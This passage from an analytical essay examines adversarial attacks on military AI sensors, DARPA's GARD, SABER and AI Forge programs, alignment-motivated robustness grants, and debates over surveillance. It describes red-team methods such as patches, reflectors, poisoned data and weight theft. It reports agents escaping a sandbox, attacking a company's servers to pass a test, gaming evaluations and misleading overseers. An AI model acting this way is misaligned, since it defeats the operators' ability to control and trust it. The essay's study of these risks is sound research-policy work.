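Radar images need a different kind of attack because paint and printed patterns don't affect them. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that bounce radar back to its source and appear as bright spots. Adding a foot-wide reflector to the center of each vehicle cut a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors brought its score back to 56. The bright spots would also attract attention. An enemy could use a transmitter to insert false signals into the radar image, but this could fool human analysts too, so the enemy would have no reason to fool only the software.

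The simple methods worked better than the sophisticated one in the audio experiment, where a program had to identify who was speaking in recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is a little unfair because the inventors of the adversarial noise meant it to defeat transcription, not speaker identification. The noise also failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. By contrast, lowering the sampling rate by only 10 percent, which a listener wouldn't notice, did serious damage.

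These results support both sides. The software was fragile, as those who warn about attacks would expect, but an enemy could have exploited it without calculating a gradient. Zhang and colleagues also described a newer, more sophisticated attack on speech systems, FAKEBOB, which needs no access to the model's internals and succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air. Such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone, but the researchers thought this class of attack might be close to practical use.

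Their advice draws on the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the side that adapted faster had the advantage. Developers can often retrain a model against a particular trick once they know about it, so the trick may work only once. However, an attack that hides something doesn't set off an alarm, so the defenders may not learn about it until they lose something.

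Zhang and colleagues also recommended combining sensors, but cited a crash that involved no attacker as a warning. In March 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times, discarding the record of her movement each time. A simple majority vote among the sensors might not have saved her, because two of the three had failed to identify her correctly.

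### Attacks through the network

RAND's conclusion covers attempts to hide physical objects, not intrusions into the computers that collect the data or train the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which reviews this risk, agrees that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but argues that hacking the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical attack, provided the attacker can get in. For the Air Force, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes strong cyber defense as the first protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

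If this is right, the best way to protect a truck detector may be to secure its training database. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes the related argument that the design of the whole system, and the procedures around it, should be treated as a defense. GARD could not test this idea because it had excluded ordinary cybersecurity, which DARPA's next program combined with defenses for machine learning.

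### SABER's exercises

DARPA concedes on the page for SABER, a program it launched in March 2025, that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks "remain largely unknown". The solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results may mislead. Researchers usually gave themselves the model's weights and complete control of its input. A real attacker has to obtain the weights and then cope with weather, glare, moving cameras and the sensor's processing. DARPA treated the published success rates as an upper limit on what attacks might achieve in practice.

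Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, was more worried about combinations of attacks. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". The slides he showed bidders mark eight places where an enemy could interfere with a drone's AI. For example, the enemy could change the terrain where the drone gathers training pictures, corrupt the link from a sensor, break into the database, alter the model's weights, or put a patch where the drone will see it.

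SABER's red team can use physical objects, adversarial machine learning, hacking and electronic warfare (interference with signals and sensors), but the damage has to come through the AI. The team may hack a vehicle to copy or change its model's weights, but not to control its steering directly. Contractors develop the tools, a government team uses them, and other research programs supply the vehicles. SABER does not make those vehicles more robust, but the red team will share what it learns with their developers.

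The 24-month plan has two exercises, with four months of preparation before them and two months to finish up afterwards.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Months of the program | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Expected sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical camera, possibly thermal |
| Red team's goal | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
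| Where bidders should plan to travel | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first uses only existing tools, to set a baseline, and the later ones use the contractors' tools. DARPA's public documents do not name the vehicles. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, another DARPA program. DARPA did not confirm this, and said only that the red team would have to consider several sensors.

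The red team starts with general information about its target, but the solicitation rules out giving it passwords, weights or ready-made backdoors in advance. DARPA told bidders that it would try white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which seems to be what GARD called a blind attack. Comparing these could show how much secrecy protects a real vehicle, as RAND's experiment did for a small classifier. The red team can learn from each experiment but can't consult the vehicle's developers between attacks. DARPA also plans to measure how the attacks affect the decisions of a person supervising the vehicle, who might notice that something is wrong.

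### A score that mixes damage with speed and cost

DARPA scores the red team with a formula called AI Red Team Effectiveness:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a vehicle that the attack slows to half speed has a $P$ of 0.5. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three $\theta$ values are weights that add up to 1 and reflect what matters most in each exercise. A higher score means a more effective attack. DARPA wants the score to beat the baseline by 10 percent in the third month of each exercise, 20 percent in the sixth and 40 percent in the ninth.

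The red team could meet these goals without showing that the attacks do much harm. Suppose the three weights are equal, and that in the baseline test the vehicle keeps 90 percent of its speed, so $P$ is 0.9, with $T$ at 0.8 and $C$ at 0.7. The sum is 0.8 and the score is 1.25. If the red team then cuts both $T$ and $C$ to 0.4, the score rises to about 1.76. That gain of 41 percent meets the final goal, though the vehicle still drives at 90 percent of its normal speed. Cheaper attacks matter to an enemy with a limited budget, but the dispute over whether attacks work is about $P$.

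The program started later than the early November 2025 date DARPA had told bidders to expect. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems dated February 1, 2026, and BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin that month. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in the field tests. If February was the program's first month, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

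Outsiders may learn little from either exercise. DARPA runs SABER as a secret-level program, requires security clearances at the exercises, and must approve anything that participants want to publish. SABER's intended users include the Pentagon's operational test office and U.S. Cyber Command, which can act on unpublished results.

### A test that could settle it

Settling the dispute would require testing sophisticated and crude attacks on the same vehicle. The red team could place a calculated patch along the route on some runs and a plain painted panel of the same size and cost on others, without telling the vehicle's operators which was which. If the vehicle failed on 30 percent of runs with the patch and 10 percent with the panel, about 60 runs of each kind would give a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The runs would have to cover different distances,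 light and weather, with all the vehicle's sensors switched on. The red team would need to work without access to the model's weights, at least at first.

A clear win for the patch under those conditions would refute the view that such attacks are impractical, at least for that type of vehicle. The case would be stronger if new patches kept working after the developers had retrained the model on old ones. If the panel did as much damage as the patch, the vehicle would be fragile, but research on adversarial examples would be the wrong remedy. If the patch worked only after the red team had broken in and stolen the model, the Pentagon would do better to spend its next dollar on guarding the network. A single failure by the red team would be weaker evidence, because a hostile government could spend far more time and money on the attack than SABER's contractors can. Outsiders could tell these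 outcomes apart only if DARPA published the damage separately from the time and cost, for each level of access.

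## Did security money change what was studied?

SABER's secret exercises show that a funder can shape research by deciding what outsiders may read about it. A broader claim is that defense money steered the whole field toward military problems and away from others. A list of grants can't settle that claim, because it depends on what researchers would have done without the money. The order of events can at least show which ideas the agencies started and which they picked up from researchers.

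### The field before GARD

Researchers began publishing on attacks against spam filters in the mid-2000s, about 15 years before GARD. When DARPA published its solicitation in February 2019, it could describe adversarial training as an established defense. Gilmer and colleagues had already counted more than fifty papers on one narrow version of the problem, and IBM had released early versions of its toolbox.

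Some of the ideas that look most like DARPA's own were also circulating among researchers. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) called for a realistic way to rank threats, and for benchmarks of attacks and defenses so that lawyers and policy makers could set reasonable standards of care. GARD's testbed and scenarios do much of what the paper called for. DARPA's complaint about attacks that work only on digital files also resembles one that Gilmer and colleagues had made the year before. This evidence suggests that researchers influenced the agency at least as much as it influenced them.

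The dates don't rule out earlier military money. Military research offices have supported university computer science in the United States for decades, and some of the early papers may have come out of such grants. But a paper's acknowledgments show only who funded it. Researchers who studied spam filters on a Navy grant might have chosen the same subject with a civilian grant.

GARD was too small to have set the direction of the whole field by itself. It had about 15 partners, several of which built tests rather than defenses. If ten teams had each published five new defenses a year, the total would have been 50 a year, and by 2023 the field was producing hundreds. The program could still have mattered a good deal in areas where few people worked, such as physical attacks on audio models.

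### Robustness grants made for alignment reasons

While GARD was running, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the Trojan Detection Challenge's prizes, also funded university research on robustness. Its largest such grant went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) laboratory of Aleksander Madry, whose name appears with adversarial training in GARD's documents. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,430,000 over three years for his research "as a means to improve AI safety".

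The other grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy used the same phrase about improving AI safety to describe its support for David Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley. It also funded early-career researchers, as recorded in *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Dimitris Tsipras)*. Robin Jia's award dates from August 2021, according to *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, a record kept by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

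| Researcher | University | Amount | Period or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Three years |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Three years |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Three years |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Three years |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | Three years |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Salaries and other costs for two graduate students |
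| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Postdoctoral research |

These seven grants add up to just under $3 million, and Madry's accounts for nearly half. DARPA's GARD award to Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland was $3.1 million, slightly more than all seven combined. Open Philanthropy's real total was higher, because it had already supported Xie in January 2021, before the grant listed here. An old Open Philanthropy newsletter also mentions a grant to the University of Tübingen in Germany, without a figure. Even so, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone, more than three times the sum in the table.

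A small grant can have a large effect on a career. A three-year award of $330,000 provides $110,000 a year, roughly enough to support one or two graduate students. A student who spends those years on robustness may keep working on it for much longer, and a foundation that funds several new professors can influence whom they hire. GARD, by contrast, paid for specified work to be done by a deadline.

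### The same research under two rationales

DARPA and Open Philanthropy funded some research that an outsider could not have told apart. A doctoral student who trains an image classifier on attacked images and measures how much accuracy it keeps would use the same loss function and perturbation budget $e$, and get the same scores, whether the goal was to protect a truck detector or, one day, a reward model. Open Philanthropy describes the subject of Raghunathan's grant as "inputs optimized to cause machine learning models to make mistakes", which would also have suited GARD's solicitation.

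Adversarial training is the clearest example of overlap between the two funders. DARPA suggested it as the baseline for GARD's teams to beat, and Open Philanthropy funded the person who had made it famous. Some laboratories may well have taken money from both, since both wanted the same small group of experts. That would show that the two rationales supported the same people, but not that either one changed what those people did.

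The rationales did lead to minor differences in the work. Jia's grant covered "out-of-distribution generalization", meaning how well a model performs on inputs unlike those it trained on, such as when a truck detector has to work in fog. GARD had excluded this problem because it dealt only with failures caused by an adversary, whereas alignment researchers worry about any situation that developers did not foresee, whether or not someone caused it deliberately.

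DARPA also chose the sensors and attacks that GARD's teams had to work on, whereas a professor with a foundation grant can usually switch from images to text if text turns out to be more interesting. DARPA had the teams defend a tracker that follows several simulated pedestrians and a land classifier that combines optical and radar images, problems that few academics would have chosen.

The influence is easier to trace in backdoor research. Mazeika and colleagues used money given for alignment reasons to build a competition on TrojAI, which an intelligence agency had set up. The competition kept TrojAI's task and usual score, the AUC, and added questions that alignment researchers care about more, such as what the hidden behavior is. The agency shaped what alignment researchers studied, at least for one contest, though they chose to build on its work and adapted it to their own interests.

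Defense money then followed the field into language models. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, DARPA gave researchers there and at New York University $1.8 million to develop benchmarks for the robustness and accuracy of large language models. Commercial chatbots had by then made language models the obvious subject, so if anyone steered researchers toward them, it was the companies that built the chatbots.

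### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

Alignment research and DARPA's robustness work officially came together on July 23, 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness. Alignment researchers had developed much of the work on interpretability and control, while DARPA had years of experience with robustness. The plan also aimed to remove regulations, speed up infrastructure and support open-source AI, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

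DARPA responded with AI Forge, which it developed with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's AI center. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight of the leading American AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. It also spoke with the people who wrote the Action Plan. In June it published 15 research challenges, five under each heading, and invited universities to respond.

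Comparing these challenges with GARD's solicitation shows how much the funders' idea of the problem had widened in seven years.

| | GARD, 2019 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs and poisoned data | Nearly the whole program | One heading out of three |
| The system's own goals | Outside the program | Central to the work on control |
| AI agents | General research excluded | Covered under all three headings |
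| Attackers | Published attacks | Attackers who adapt, including other AI systems |
| Meaning of "deception" | An outsider fools the model | Also, the model may mislead the people in charge of it |
| Military needs | Military data excluded | The reason for choosing the challenges |

In 2026, DARPA uses terms familiar to alignment researchers. It distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people wanted, from goal misgeneralization, where a model learns something that works in training but fails in a new situation. It warns that agents may learn to recognize tests and "game" them, and it wants red teams to look for deception and "goal drift". It asks for designs that assume an agent may not be trustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from what its operator intends.

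That last challenge concerns sandboxes, the isolated environments in which people run agents. DARPA asked for sandboxes that limit what an agent can do and come with strong evidence that the limits hold. It published the challenge in June, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The argument about a system's own aims gave people reason to expect this, which an attack on a truck detector would not have done.

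So the alignment agenda changed the security agenda here, as well as the reverse. The evidence is partly circumstantial, because shared words don't prove that DARPA took the ideas from alignment researchers. But GARD did not address a system's goals, which alignment researchers had been writing about for years. The eight companies at the workshop are another likely route for these ideas, since large AI developers have their own alignment teams.

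Many alignment researchers seem to have had little objection. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, an announcement from DARPA program manager Matthew Marge, appeared on *LessWrong*, a website where many of them discuss their work. Its introduction calls the program "a crucial step to ensure alignment research gets deployed into government and military applications". One post can't represent a whole field, but it shows that some people in it saw defense agencies as customers for their research rather than rivals for control of its direction.

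### What came of it by late 2026

Marge's announcement described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, published by the company that runs the program's website, the first round limits each project to $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. Universities separately estimate the computing they need. A Pentagon release that appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy* puts AI Forge at $40 million, but doesn't make clear who pays or over how long. That would be enough for 26 projects of the maximum size, and is close to the rough estimates of GARD's total cost.

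Universities were eager to take part. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request, and in late August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, though the program had no active projects or published results at that point. All but Stanford of the six American universities in the table of foundation grants had joined, as had Maryland and Georgia Tech, which had worked on GARD. Joining the forum only makes a university eligible to apply, so membership shows interest rather than funding.

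By late November DARPA had issued a second set of challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine of them under four headings. The new heading is "AI Assurance", which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Adversarial robustness accounts for two of the nine challenges, down from five of 15 in the first set. Poisoned data and backdoors no longer have their own challenge, though one of the remaining titles, about keeping AI secure "through compromise and disruption", could include them. A new challenge under the control heading deals with AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

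Counting titles is a crude measure, but it doesn't suggest that traditional security problems are crowding out alignment problems in AI Forge. If anything, the program is doing less work on GARD's subject as it turns to agents. AI Forge's effect on research overall is harder to judge, because nobody can yet compare the work it funds with what the same laboratories would otherwise have done.

AI Forge limits some choices more tightly than an ordinary research grant. According to GovSignals, a university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge, with a signed endorsement from its administration. Two professors with different ideas therefore have to compete within their university before DARPA sees either proposal. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, which excludes some researchers in the field.

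In a few challenges, DARPA has also decided in advance a question that some researchers would want to study. In one, it asks for ways to protect models that keep learning after deployment, and takes the position that the operational benefits of such learning "outweigh the risks". If a drone's detector updated itself from every picture it took, an enemy could park harmless trucks in its path for months and slowly teach it to ignore them. A researcher might conclude that no drone should learn this way, but DARPA has already rejected that conclusion and is paying for ways to make the practice safer.

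DARPA sets similar conditions elsewhere. It wants sandboxes that don't degrade "mission effectiveness" and interventions that don't disrupt "fast-paced mission operations". These are reasonable requests from an organization that intends to use the systems. Alignment researchers share DARPA's view of what could go wrong with an agent, but one option they discuss is missing from these requests, which is not to deploy a system until people can control it.

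### From safety to security

Governments also renamed their AI testing bodies. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The center would still evaluate models, look for vulnerabilities and serve as the industry's main contact in government. FedScoop judged its role to be "more or less the same", and NIST (2025) confirmed the center would stay within NIST.

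The center's name had changed again by November 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that researchers already use "superintelligence" for an AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Such an AI is what many alignment researchers fear most, but the center's work concerns today's commercial systems.

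NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) says that its evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Evaluators can already test whether a model helps to write malware, but it's much harder to demonstrate that a future system would resist its operators, so this focus favors the funders' kind of risk over the alignment researchers' kind. However, NIST also features a post from the center's research blog about agents that cheat on evaluations, which is an alignment subject, and the July breach made cheating by agents a demonstrable risk too.

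The center must also look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. TrojAI addresses the same problem, but the center's mandate applies it to foreign models. Alignment researchers look for similar behavior in American models, though they worry about flawed training rather than sabotage. An inspector could use much the same tools for both, and the choice of which models to inspect first is as much political as technical.

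Britain's government made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not on bias or freedom of speech. Three months earlier, the government had announced a separate Laboratory for AI Security Research, where the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and several universities study how AI affects national security. The laboratory added a security program alongside an existing safety one, but the renaming displaced work on whether AI systems treat people fairly, which has never been a priority for either the defense funders or most alignment researchers.

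### Influence that documents show and influence that people infer

It helps to sort these claims by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA decided which problems GARD's teams worked on | Its solicitation, its exclusions and the test scenarios | Shown |
| TrojAI shaped some alignment research | The Trojan Detection Challenge used it as a starting point | Shown, for one competition |
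| DARPA wants to influence researchers outside its programs | Its own description of AI Forge | Shown as an aim, not as a result |
| Alignment ideas changed what DARPA funds | The new vocabulary and topics, and the companies at its workshop | Inferred, but likely |
| Defense money changed what the field as a whole studied | The money arrived and some topics grew | Inferred |
| New names changed what the testing institutes do | Changed duties on paper, with much of the work continuing | Inferred, and apparently a small effect in the United States |

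DARPA is unusually frank about its aims. It writes that its focus on security "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security needs. It hopes to make the problems less risky so that companies will invest in them, and it offers those companies a way to gain credibility in national security and "align with U.S. policy priorities". These statements are evidence that at least one defense agency has tried to steer AI research. But DARPA announced these aims in June 2026, too recently to have achieved them by November, and GARD's solicitation contains no similar statements.

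Testing whether money changed the field would require a comparison group. Suppose that 10 percent of the robustness papers from GARD's laboratories dealt with physical patches before the program and 40 percent did so afterwards, while the share at similar laboratories without GARD money rose from 10 to 30 percent over the same years. Most of the change would then have happened anyway, and the money would explain about 10 of the 30 points. That estimate could be too high if DARPA, which chose the laboratories, picked those already moving toward patches, or too low if unfunded researchers copied GARD's tools.

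GARD spent much of its effort on shared tools, which may also have influenced what people studied. A free toolbox that includes patch attacks makes patches easier to study, and a student who never applied for a grant might choose a subject because Armory has a dataset for it. This influence would not appear in a paper's acknowledgements, and it would be fairly mild, since tools make some research easier without preventing other research.

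### The objection that robustness strengthens the wrong people

Some lawyers and scholars disagree that everybody should want more robust machine learning. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) argues that attackers aren't always in the wrong, and urges researchers to talk to protesters and others who attack systems "for socially beneficial reasons". It draws on efforts to stop the misuse of spyware, which governments also buy for security and some use against their critics. Two years earlier, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* had asked researchers to consider the benefits of adversarial examples as well as the harm.

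The main example is face recognition. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarizes the argument that machine learning lets an authoritarian state watch its population on a scale that was not possible before. People might respond by wearing patterned clothes or glasses that confuse the cameras. The state might then adopt methods that work despite the patterns, or recognize people by their irises or the way they walk. In the terms of GARD's solicitation, the person wearing the glasses is the "adversary", and someone who publishes a better defense has helped the state.

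The formula for adversarial training is the same whether the correct answer is "truck" or the name of a protester, and a defense that restores one will tend to restore the other. Suppose that 1,000 people at a demonstration wear glasses that hide nine in ten faces from an undefended system, so that it identifies 100 of them. If a defense cuts the glasses' success rate to three in ten, the system identifies 700.

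How often defenses like GARD's help police identify protesters depends on whether physical attacks on recognition systems work outside the laboratory. RAND's patches mostly failed in the desert. If patterned glasses fail as well, police don't need GARD's defenses to beat them, and ordinary improvements in cameras and accuracy threaten protesters far more. Drones wouldn't need much defending either. The funders' case and the political objection both assume that physical attacks work, which is uncertain. A skeptic should therefore discount both, and someone who takes the threat to drones seriously should also take the harm to protesters seriously.

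The objection also applies to targeting. A detector that resists patches makes a weapon more dependable, which troubles people who don't want armies to have such weapons. But an enemy could also use a patch to make a school bus look like a tank, and a robust detector would protect the children on the bus. Which effect is larger depends on who operates the weapon and under what rules, and a robustness program doesn't control either.

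### Safety thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to the merged agenda on different grounds. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that should be made democratically. In their account, talk of an arms race and of speculative "existential" risks has allowed these groups to replace the established methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones. They call this "safety revisionism" and think it speeds up military adoption of AI while lowering the standards for these systems.

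Here, a risk threshold is the level of risk that a society or a person is willing to accept, and engineers should set it before they build. GARD's scores were not thresholds of this kind. If an attack cuts a truck classifier's accuracy from 90 to 10 percent, a defense that meets GARD's final goal of 0.95 brings it back to 86 percent. The classifier still gets 14 attacked pictures in 100 wrong. Whether that is safe enough depends on what the drone using the classifier does next. An operator could accept it in a system that only suggests where to look, but a regulator who allowed one failure in 1,000 for a system that fires weapons would reject it.

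AI Forge partly addresses this complaint. DARPA wants evidence of a kind that certification officials could trace and audit, and it added a heading on assurance in its second round. However, it has asked for ways to measure risk without saying how much risk is too much, and it does not treat failure to meet a threshold as a reason to stop.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they group alignment concerns with the hype. Their paper appeared in April 2025, and 15 months later about 700 agents attacked a real company's servers to pass a test. Loss of control over agents is therefore no longer only speculation, though the attack doesn't establish an existential risk. The attack also supports part of their argument, since people following an established safety discipline would have asked how the sandbox might fail before anyone ran the test.

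### The funders' reply

Defense officials have answered these objections only indirectly. They argue that insecure AI endangers everyone who depends on it, including civilians, and that companies won't fix problems that bring no quick profit. Turek told DefenseScoop that DARPA released GARD's tools to "raise defenses broadly", and that his office wanted AI "that we can bet our lives on". Draper's example of a city full of self-driving cars is about getting people home safely and doesn't address protesters.

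This reply is strong for cars and medical devices. Almost nobody has a good reason to make an ambulance misread a stop sign, so protecting ambulances from this benefits nearly everybody. The reply is weaker for surveillance, because broad defenses are also available to police forces and governments that use cameras against their own citizens, and GARD released its tools to every country. Giving individuals powerful software may favor open societies, as Draper assumed, but secret police can download the same software.

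Open release does help people trying to evade surveillance. IBM's toolbox contains attacks as well as defenses, so a privacy group can use it to design a pattern against a camera system and test whether the pattern works. If DARPA had kept the defenses secret for government use, protesters would have had nothing to practice against. Classified work such as SABER doesn't give them that opportunity.

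The spyware comparison suggests instead controlling who buys finished surveillance systems and leaving the research open. Research funders can't do much of this themselves. GovSignals reports that AI Forge expects its projects to use permissive open-source licenses and encourages Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use the software for any lawful purpose without asking. Once a team releases a defense on those terms, neither the team nor DARPA can refuse it to a particular police force. Only export rules, procurement law or the courts could keep it from that force.
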